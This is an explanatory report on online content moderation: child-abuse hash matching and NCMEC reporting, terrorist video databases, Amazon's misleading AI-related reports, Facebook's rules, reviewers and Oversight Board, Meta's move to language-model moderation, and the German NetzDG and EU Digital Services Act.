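US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended this duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. The law does not require companies to search for this material or these crimes, so a company that does not search has little to report. The law also does not specify what a report must contain, as Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* points out, so a company can comply without telling the police where the crime may have happened or who may have committed it.

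According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 did any reporting in 2025. Five of those sent more than three quarters of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received that year. Use of the hash list is also voluntary, and 78 companies had access to it. NCMEC's analysts review each picture or video at least three times before adding it to the list.

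The list is valuable because the same images circulate for years. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, only 48% were unique, and of the 26.3 million videos, only 28% were. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over two decades. Farid says that more than 95% of the reports in 2018, when companies reported over 45 million files, came from PhotoDNA. That figure shows how much reporting depended on matching, but it doesn't measure how many new images the companies missed.

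Outside researchers have had little chance to check any of this on real material because they generally cannot hold the images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that can, but had received no positive response. They tested celebrity portraits instead, and acknowledge that these may give different error rates.

Matching also requires the service to see the file, which end-to-end encryption prevents. Farid objected to Facebook's plan to encrypt its messaging in 2019, because most CyberTipline reports came from there. He proposed that the phone compute the hash before it encrypts the picture. Apple designed a similar system in 2021 and withdrew it after strong criticism. The critics worried mainly that governments might later add other material to the list. Steinebach makes the same point about PhotoDNA, which will look for any picture whose hash is in the database.

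### Terrorist videos

Farid proposed in 2016 that companies use the technology against terrorist material. He told The World (2017) that the companies first said the technology did not exist and then, once it did, raised legal and free speech objections. By mid-2017 they were promising to do more. In Dartmouth's *Farid to Facebook (and Others)* (2017), Farid linked this change to criticism and threats of legislation from Britain, the European Union and the United States.

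In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the project. A company that removes a recruitment video can add the video's hash to the database, and the other companies can then find copies on their own services. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove them. With NCMEC's list, by contrast, one organisation checks every entry against a definition that all the users share.

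The companies had little choice, because they had no common definition. As The World noted, "terrorist messaging" is loosely defined and is not in itself illegal under US law. A picture of child sexual abuse, by contrast, is illegal whoever posts it. A recruiter, a news channel and a researcher collecting evidence of war crimes could all post the same execution video, and their files may have the same hash. Facebook at one time let users share videos of beheadings. The forum kept the database manageable by concentrating on groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, mainly al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their associates, which left out attackers who belonged to no listed group.

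On 15 March 2019 one such attacker killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast. The first user complaint arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began, when it had already ended. Facebook's classifiers also failed to detect the attack. The company said it had too few examples of such footage to train them, and that software could confuse real shootings with similar-looking harmless footage, such as video games.

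Once Facebook had a copy of the video, it could compute hashes and block other copies. It said that it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Up to 300,000 copies, a fifth of the total, therefore appeared on the site before Facebook removed them, and the count excludes any that it never found. People had re-edited the video or filmed it off their screens, which changes the picture much more than the cropping that defeated PhotoDNA in Steinebach's test. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well.

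Within a year, Facebook had begun to suspend people from live broadcasting after a single serious breach of its rules, and New Zealand and France had launched the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments by governments and companies on terrorist material online. GIFCT had also announced that it would become an independent organisation with its own staff, widened the database to cover attacks like the one in Christchurch, and adopted a protocol for sharing hashes while an attack is still spreading online. Members first used the protocol in October 2019, after a gunman in Halle, Germany, livestreamed his attack on a synagogue. Since June 2022, EU law has required services to remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an official order.

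Shared lists have not solved the problem of new videos. When a gunman livestreamed a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming site Twitch ended the stream within two minutes. Someone had already saved a copy, and it drew more than three million views on another site.

### Amazon's million reports

AI developers came to use matching because of their training data. Models learn from large collections of pictures and text, much of it from the public web, and these inevitably include some abuse images. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they check for such images, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, a republished Bloomberg investigation. Amazon also checks, and its reports produced a misleading statistic in the debate about AI and child safety.

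NCMEC began counting reports with a connection to generative AI in January 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gave totals of 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. These are counts of reports, though many people took them as counts of AI-made images.

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* later put the half-year figure at 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier. The press release for a Senate bill cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-made material was spreading at an alarming rate.

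Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had reason to doubt this reading. She and her colleagues had interviewed NCMEC and technology companies for a 2025 report on AI-made abuse images, and had learned that NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical instructions, ticking it means that a file is believed to be AI-generated. But companies also ticked it when a user typed a request for such an image, when someone uploaded a known abuse image to a chatbot, or when a scan found an old photograph in training data. These reports look alike unless the company adds an explanation in a text field.

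In late January 2026, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-made material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that all 380,000 were matches between training data and a database of known images of real victims. At least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 therefore contained no AI-made abuse images, though the public and Congress had believed otherwise for six months.

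Pfefferkorn blamed both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC designs the form, had known for about a year that companies used the box in different ways, and published the totals in autumn 2025 without explaining them. Amazon could have cleared up the confusion in a few sentences. Reports from its AI unit rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day, and Pfefferkorn asked whether NCMEC had ever called to find out why.

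NCMEC replied promptly that it was in the early stages of a multi-year modernisation of the reporting system to allow more detailed reports. It said that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so even with a better form, reports would be only as good as the information companies chose to enter. Amazon's reports, it said, had included minimal data, without even the file in question or its hash. "They choose not to give detail," NCMEC wrote. Pfefferkorn accepted much of this but still thought NCMEC should improve the form, noting that it had no dedicated field for a PhotoDNA match.

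Many of the reports were not correct matches. Amazon said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned this only the week before. Amazon's staff then reviewed the whole year's reports. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) reported that 4,376 of the 1,098,047 possible abuse images found in training data were real. Amazon retracted its reports of the other 99.6%, which were false positives.

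Amazon had scanned billions of items, so the false matches made up less than 0.1% of what it checked, but genuine abuse images were far rarer. The loose threshold was sensible for cleaning a training set, since discarding a harmless picture does a developer almost no harm, but it was bad for reports to the police, who have to spend time on each one. Amazon already handled customers' photographs differently. According to Amazon's account of its work against such material, human reviewers verify positive matches on Amazon Photos, which reported 21,437 images in 2025.

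Even correct matches were no use to investigators, because Amazon had not recorded where the pictures came from. NCMEC told the Senate that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the underlying content. Grassley, who chairs the committee, opened an inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies in April 2026. One was xAI, whose Grok chatbot has produced sexualised images of children. More than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports were originally unusable because they lacked user information.

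By August Amazon had started having people review reports before submission and including source addresses and files, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. NCMEC credited the inquiry with improving reports from all eight companies. Some changes had started earlier, since NCMEC had already noticed better reporting from Amazon and xAI in the first months of 2026.

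### How many images are AI-made

NCMEC still had several hundred thousand AI-related reports for 2025 after excluding Amazon's. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published in March 2026, gave the kind of breakdown Pfefferkorn had wanted.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images that companies identified in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
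| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate them with an uploaded image and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI tools to abuse files without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but the report did not show how | More than 133,000 |

After the Bloomberg article, Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-made abuse images were "very low-volume". She relied partly on Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline and had told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports arrived in "really, really small volumes". This is hard to reconcile with the table, in which NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate such images. But in most of these cases someone uploaded an abuse file to an AI tool without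 typing a request, and the category does not show how often the tool produced a new image.

The totals are still changing. By August 2026 NCMEC had removed Amazon's reports from its running count, and its *Generative AI (GAI)* gave "more than 400,000" for 2025 instead of 1.5 million. The number of reports too vague to classify had grown from 133,000 to more than 200,000.

The reports can also understate the problem. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files marked only about 11,000. Google has since started labelling such files automatically. In the 30 days before its announcement in August 2026, its classifiers tagged about 50,000 files as likely AI-generated, around 6% of those they analysed (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*). That is almost a third as many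 as NCMEC's staff labelled in three years. AI-made images may be increasing quickly, but some of the difference must come from the method, since software can check every file and classifiers make some mistakes.

Once an AI-made image circulates, people can add it to a shared list like any other. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people anonymously request the removal of sexual images of themselves that were taken before they turned 18 or made with AI. NCMEC sends each image's hash to participating platforms, which can use it to find copies. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos.

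## Facebook's speech rules, reviewers and appeals

Shared hash lists could not help Facebook identify newly written insults. Whether an insult breaks a rule can depend on its wording, its target and the country where people read it, so Facebook needed written rules and people to apply them. At first it had very few written rules and very few people reviewing posts.

### From one page to a rulebook

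Charlotte Willner joined Facebook in 2007, three years after its launch, as one of its first moderators. According to The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself*, the written guidelines were then about a page long, and staff often summed them up as removing anything that "makes you feel bad in your gut". Her husband, Dave Willner, joined the next year as one of twelve full-time moderators and later ran the company's content policy. He remembered the guidelines as a list of examples, such as "We delete nudity", with no reasons given.

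A reviewer with only a list of examples has to guess whenever a new kind of case comes up. Dave Willner drafted fuller rules of roughly 15,000 words. In November 2009, Facebook set up a team of about twelve people specialising in content moderation. Jud Hoffman, a lawyer and Facebook's new global policy manager, had the job of consolidating the draft and publishing a set of Community Standards for users. The public standards were less detailed than the rules reviewers followed.

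By 2012 Facebook based much of its thinking about hate speech on a distinction between institutions and people. Users could attack an institution, such as a religion or a country, but not its members, so "I hate Islam" was allowed and "I hate Muslims" was not. A reviewer can apply this rule quickly, and two reviewers will usually reach the same answer, though the rule may seem odd to anyone who feels insulted by both statements. When the video *Innocence of Muslims* provoked riots that year, Hoffman's team watched it, found no attack on Muslims as people, and left it on the site.

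Precise rules go wrong in cases their authors did not foresee. Reviewers deleted the famous photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because she was naked, as The New York Review of Books recounts, and kept removing videos of the war in Syria that an exiled artist had posted as news. Facebook usually responded to complaints about such removals by adding an exception. Data & Society's *Facebook Can't Moderate in Secret Anymore* argued that the company had kept extending this procedure for a decade, "to less and less benefit". Meta, as the company has called itself since 2021, now rarely uses its exception for newsworthy posts, and recorded only 44 decisions between June 2024 and June 2025 to leave up a post that broke the rules on those grounds.

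In 2017 the *Guardian* published leaked copies of Facebook's internal rules. They caused an outcry, partly because they allowed threats of violence against women and children if the threats were not too specific, according to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018). On 24 April 2018 Facebook published the guidelines itself, which filled 27 pages and defined more than 20 offences (Bateyko, *Week in Review*, 2018). Bickert said in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) that the rules had not changed.

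Facebook announced its first appeals for individual posts on the same day, fourteen years after its launch. Until then, users could appeal only if they lost a whole profile, Page or group. The change also let them contest the removal of a post for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. Bickert, the vice president in charge of the policy, promised that a person would always review each appeal, typically within 24 hours. Users still could not appeal when Facebook left up a post they had reported.

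Facebook's regular enforcement figures go back to the last quarter of 2017. They cover how much material Facebook acted on, how much of it the company found before a user complained, and how much it restored. No single law requires these reports, according to Kieran Maynard's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an online version of the data.

### The reviewers

Facebook had twelve moderators in 2008 and more than 7,500 reviewers by April 2018, an increase of over 40% from a year earlier. The reviewers were part of a safety and security team of 15,000, which Facebook planned to expand to 20,000 by the end of the year, according to AFP's *Facebook unveils appeal process for when it removes posts* (2018). In 2020, an estimated 15,000 people worked as moderators, according to MercatorNet's *How can Facebook possibly police itself?*

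Many of Facebook's reviewers worked for outside firms such as Accenture. They often had only seconds to decide on a post. Because they reviewed so many posts, even a low error rate produced many errors. In 2018, Vice calculated from Facebook's accuracy targets that the company was still making tens of thousands of mistakes a day.

The work also harmed some reviewers. Former moderators sued Facebook, saying the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. In Kenya, the contractor Sama employed low-paid staff to view some of the most disturbing material on the internet, and critics called it a "sweatshop" because of how it treated them, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

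A 2019 investigation by the technology site The Verge found that reviewers at one contractor could not bring phones, pens or even gum wrappers to their desks. The Slate Star Codex blog post *In Mod We Trust* (2019) called Facebook's approach dehumanizing but argued that most of these restrictions were a defensive response to earlier bad press. That may explain the ban on phones, but it does not explain the very low pay of people who watched violent videos for a living.

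### Myanmar

Facebook's reviewers worked in more than 40 languages by April 2018, but people posted in many more. One moderator described an office-wide rule to approve any post in a language that nobody on hand could read. Mind Matters (2019) quotes this from an investigation by Max Fisher in the *New York Times*.

Under that rule, a post calling for murder could stay up even after someone reported it. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killings and expulsions against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Fisher wrote that posts encouraging ethnic cleansing had routinely stayed up in Myanmar and Sri Lanka, and that the approval rule may have contributed to the violence.

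One moderator's account is not enough to establish how many attackers had read such posts, or whether the posts changed what they did, but the failure in moderation is clear enough. Facebook had a rule against hate speech and a button for reporting it, but neither was any use without someone who could read the reports. Software could not easily replace that person, because a classifier for Burmese needs examples labelled by people who read Burmese. Opening a website to a new country costs almost nothing, so a company can gain millions of users there before it hires anyone who understands their language.

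### Prevalence

Facebook prefers to measure its success by prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Suppose people view posts a million times in an hour. One hateful post gets 900 views before a reviewer removes it, and 40 others get five views each. Together they account for 1,100 views, so the prevalence of hate speech is 0.11%, or 11 views per 10,000.

If Facebook had blocked the 40 unpopular posts at upload, it could have reported 40 removals, but prevalence would have fallen only to 0.09%. Blocking just the popular post would have cut prevalence to 0.02%. This difference is the main argument for measuring prevalence. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to testing air for pollution, where regulators measure the concentration that people breathe.

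Facebook cannot examine every view, so it draws a sample and has reviewers label it. The resulting estimate includes hateful posts that nobody reported or that a reviewer wrongly approved, as long as the people labelling the sample recognise them. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the first figure for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views between July and September 2020. A year later Facebook (2021) put it at 0.05%.

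Hateful material can make up a small percentage of views and still be seen many times. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* estimated that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hateful material 577,430 times a year, or about six times each. At that rate, three billion users would see it about 17 billion times a year, roughly three times the institute's own worldwide total.

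A worldwide average can also hide a crisis in one country, like the one in Myanmar. If a country accounts for 1% of Facebook's views, and 2% of the views there are of incitement to violence, those views add only 0.02 percentage points to the global figure.

Prevalence also depends on the rules, because a post no longer counts once the company decides to allow it. For some offences, the measure excludes cases by design. Facebook's bullying figure covered only content the company removed without a user report, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, although the victim is often the only person who can tell an insult from a joke between friends.

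### The Oversight Board

Under its 2018 appeals process, Facebook still judged its own decisions. The company then created the Oversight Board, a kind of private supreme court that took its first cases in 2020. The Board's early members included a former prime minister and a Nobel laureate, and its decisions on posts bind even Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, according to The New Yorker's *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court*.

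Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can apply to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board accepts only a few cases, looking for those that represent a wider problem, and a panel of its members judges each one against Meta's rules and human rights standards. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post. Its recommendations on the rules and the software are not binding, but Meta has to answer them publicly.

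One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases concerned a Brazilian Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier trained to find nudity had removed it, although Meta's rules allowed nipples in pictures about breast cancer and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. In July 2021, Meta improved how its software handles text in such pictures. According to the Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, in 30 days in early 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

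The Board has also found harmful posts that Meta wrongly left up. Meta's software left up a Polish post that urged transgender people to kill themselves, using a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag and a phrase about curtains that "hang themselves". In another case, Meta removed an AI-made nude image resembling an American public figure but left up one resembling an Indian public figure until the Board took the case. Meta had added the image of the American to its matching database because of press coverage, but added the image of the Indian only after the Board asked why it was missing.

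By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility" of 80% of them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Exploring feasibility commits the company to little, but some of the resulting changes have affected many people. One recommendation led Meta to let users clear a first minor strike by completing a short course on the rule they broke. The programme removed more than two million strikes in three months of 2025, and nearly half the users who answered a question about it said they had not known the rule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

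The Board independently checks particular decisions and the systems behind them. It cannot estimate how often Meta is wrong overall, because it picks cases for their importance and Meta removes millions of items a day. The Board did not agree to review how Meta disables whole accounts until late 2025, though losing an account can harm a user far more than losing one post.

### The profession and its cuts

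American lawyers, strongly influenced by American ideas about free speech, wrote most of the early content policy at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. By 2018 Bickert, a former prosecutor, had a team in 11 offices that included a former rape crisis counsellor, an academic who studied hate organisations, a human rights lawyer and a teacher. In 2020 people in the field founded the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) so that those who had learned the work at different companies could share training and experience.

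The job cuts began soon afterwards, when Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and dismantled much of its trust and safety operation. According to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common on the site and those for transgender people 62% more common. X sued CCDH, saying that its work had driven away advertisers, and lost in March 2024. The counts do not measure how many people saw the posts. X had also restored many suspended accounts, so the job cuts alone cannot explain the increase.

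In May 2026, Meta announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, which had paid outside organisations to check claims in posts, and narrowed its rules on hateful conduct. Its software would keep scanning for illegal material and severe violations, but the company would mostly wait for someone to complain before acting on lesser ones. It began testing Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, to replace the fact-checkers.

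Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* attributes the change to politics. Donald Trump, about to return to the White House, had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and the newsletter argues that Zuckerberg had given up on satisfying both parties. Meta said it made the change because it was making too many mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. That error rate is a good reason to require more certainty before software deletes a post, but a weaker reason to change which attacks the rules forbid.

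Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025 and had cut them by more than 75% by the summer. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, objected that removing fewer posts naturally leads to fewer wrong removals. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals a day with 100 mistakes to 250 removals with 25, its mistakes fall by 75%, but 10% of its removals are still wrong.

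The later figures partly support SMEX. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of removals that were wrong at about one in ten, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram. That is an improvement if the true figure in December 2024 was near two in ten, but hardly any if it was near one in ten. Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, but this figure is low mainly because Meta never removes most posts.

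Meta reported that prevalence stayed roughly level for most offences. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such material, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled samples |
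| Last of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure tripled in eighteen months. Rule changes, events and the way Meta measures all contributed to the rise, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one added.

Hate speech is even harder to assess. The Online Hate Prevention Institute notes that Facebook removed 79% less of it after the change with little or no effect on prevalence, and says this "should not be possible". But it could happen if most of the posts Facebook used to remove had few viewers, like the 40 unpopular posts in the example above, or if the new rules stopped counting many of them as hate speech. The published numbers fit both explanations, and the second would be worse for the people those posts attack.

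*Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a June 2026 CCDH study that found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta has rejected a similar claim about antisemitic posts. The CCDH finding could be right even if Meta's prevalence figures are accurate, because CCDH counted comments and Meta's figures measure a share of views. The Oversight Board had already asked Meta in April 2025 to assess how the new rules affect human rights and to report on this every six months.

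### From reviewers to language models

On 19 March 2026 Meta said it would use more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside contractors to moderate content. Meta said the systems, which run on large language models, were better at spotting scams, fake celebrity accounts and sexual solicitation, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). A language model can read a written policy and the context of a post, which older classifiers handled badly. Meta also said the systems would cover 98% of the languages that people use online. If they work well in all those languages, they would fix much of what went wrong in Myanmar.

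AI had already replaced human reviewers for about half of the requests Meta used to send them, and Meta planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The newspaper expected this to save Meta billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its reason was quality. AI models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so a company that lets its reviewers go will have fewer new decisions for training and checking the models.

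In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the result was "a mess". They said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some of the remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams found that they no longer existed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

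These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Meta's figures are averages, and a system can do better on average while doing worse in Amharic. The Oversight Board had warned companies about this, urging them not to judge models by English tests or by combined tests that give English too much weight. A better system can also leave users worse off if nobody is available to correct its remaining mistakes. In 2018 Bickert had promised that a person would handle every appeal against the removal of a post. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that by July 2026 Meta's software was wrongly deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that users often had to appeal to more AI.

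Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, both may miss the same coded insult, and measured prevalence would be too low. Human reviewers who label part of the sample independently would reveal this.

In March 2026 the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the change in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, citing the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrible material. They also warned that such models still struggle with sarcasm and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight. By October the Board had early, confidential access to Meta's system and was preparing guidance for the whole industry, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When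 Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The access lets the Board check Meta's claims against the system itself, but confidentiality may limit what it can tell the public.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has changed its position more. In April 2020, as platforms rapidly automated moderation during the pandemic, it argued that the automation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In July 2026, in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), it accepted that the automation would be permanent and argued that accountability must keep pace with it.

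## European law on how platforms moderate: NetzDG and the Digital Services Act

Facebook wrote its own speech rules, chose which figures to publish and designed its own appeals process. From January 2018, German law removed some of those choices.

### Twenty-four hours

The Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It created no new speech offences, as The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression think tank, points out. It listed existing sections of the Criminal Code (*Network Enforcement Act*, 2017) and set deadlines for removing posts that broke them (European Audiovisual Observatory).

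Under NetzDG, a network had to check each user complaint immediately. It had 24 hours from the complaint to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post, and seven days to remove an unlawful post that needed more thought. It had to tell the person who complained what it had decided and, according to ITIF's *Germany’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), keep deleted posts for at least ten weeks as evidence. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report in German every six months on how it handled them. Companies that systematically failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million.

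Critics expected the networks to delete too much. A company could be fined for leaving illegal posts up, but not for deleting legal ones, so a reviewer in doubt had a reason to delete. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in *Germany* (2017) that the courts' limited role did nothing about over-blocking and gave little protection to networks that left posts up in good faith. It wanted Germany to repeal the law, but suggested keeping the reporting duty.

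The reports that the networks then had to publish allow a rough test of this fear. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the reports for the second half of 2018.

| Network | Complaints | Items removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 256,462 | 23,165 | 9% |
| YouTube | 250,957 | 54,644 | 22% |
| Facebook | 500 | | |

Twitter and YouTube did not delete everything that people reported. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show that the removals were correct, because nobody outside the companies had judged the posts. If 5% of the posts reported to Twitter were illegal, more than 10,000 of its removals were mistakes. If 10% were illegal, it may have removed none by mistake and left about 2,500 illegal posts up. The companies' reports also left out posts that a network removed under its own rules without a complaint under the law, so a cautious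 company could have tightened those rules without the extra removals appearing in its reports.

Facebook's 500 complaints are hard to believe beside Twitter's quarter of a million, and observers blamed Facebook's complicated complaints procedure. If a reporting duty counts only complaints made in a particular way, a network could keep its official numbers low by making the form hard to use.

Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which enforced NetzDG, fined Facebook €2 million on 2 July 2019, eighteen months after the law's duties took effect. According to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019), the office fined Facebook because it had under-reported the complaints it received. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) traces the under-reporting to Facebook's first report, from July 2018. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the office also said Facebook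 had not properly explained how it handled complaints.

By the end of May 2020 the office had opened about 1,440 proceedings, most of them after someone reported a network, and had closed 583. It had imposed one fine, which was not yet final, according to figures supplied to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The fine was for breaching the reporting duty, which ARTICLE 19 had wanted to keep, so in the law's first two and a half years the office had not fined anyone for missing the 24-hour deadline.

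The German government (2020) nevertheless wrote in a draft amendment that NetzDG had "generally proven itself". In 2023 it announced that it would repeal the law. By then the European Union had its own law, the Digital Services Act, which took a different approach.

### What the Digital Services Act asks for instead

The Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly regulates how a platform reaches its moderation decisions and what it tells other people about them. It sets no fixed number of hours for removing a reported post, and it leaves other EU laws and the laws of each country to determine which posts are illegal.

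Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give the author a specific reason. The author can complain to the platform and, if that fails, take the dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Users can also complain to a national authority in their own language, according to the European Parliament.

The Act is much stricter with services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates and supervises these services, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for smaller ones. The law professor Steve Peers describes the largest services' duties in *Digital Services Act* (2026). At least once a year, they must assess the "systemic risks" they pose, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children, and then reduce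 those risks. They must also pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry, and let researchers use their data.

The annual risk assessment is the DSA's biggest departure from NetzDG. A German regulator could ask whether Facebook had removed a particular post in time, whereas the Commission can ask whether Facebook's ranking software keeps showing such posts to more people, which no single complaint would reveal. But a missed 24-hour deadline is much easier to establish than a poor risk assessment.

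The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, with further penalties if the company still does not comply. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing binding commitments with the Commission. Regulators can ask for a ban only in extreme cases, essentially when a platform refuses to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved.

The first fine came nearly five years after the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020). The dates below come from that document, European Sources Online and the Commission's enforcement log.

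| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 23 April 2022 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agree on a text |
| 5 July and 4 October 2022 | The Parliament and then the Council adopt it |
| 16 November 2022 | The Act enters into force |
| 25 April 2023 | The Commission designates the first very large services |
| August 2023 | The stricter duties begin to bind those services |
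| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens its first formal proceedings, against X |
| 17 February 2024 | The Act applies to online intermediaries of every size |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission imposes its first fine, on X |

Companies were meanwhile fighting their designations in court. The online shops Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and appealed.

### The fine on X

The Commission fined X €120 million for three failures of transparency, none of which concerned whether X should have removed or kept a post (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*; Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of a verified identity, which exposed users to impersonation and scams. Its advertising archive was unreliable and left out information that researchers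 needed. X also obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

X then had to propose remedies. In July 2026 the European Commission approved its plan covering the archive and researchers (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised better search tools for its advertisements and a way for outside software to query them. It also promised to screen researchers' applications faster, give successful applicants public data for free, and stop using its contract terms to forbid them from collecting public data automatically.

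The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had told the Commission in June that the plan was insufficient. The Commission accepted it anyway, but clarified several points that X must take into account. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. It must then submit an independent audit and follow all its recommendations. This audit matters more than usual because the Board's main objection was to the plan's audit measures.

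X and Musk have also asked the General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the American government applied to join the case on their side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) calls the case the first challenge to a DSA enforcement decision to reach that court.

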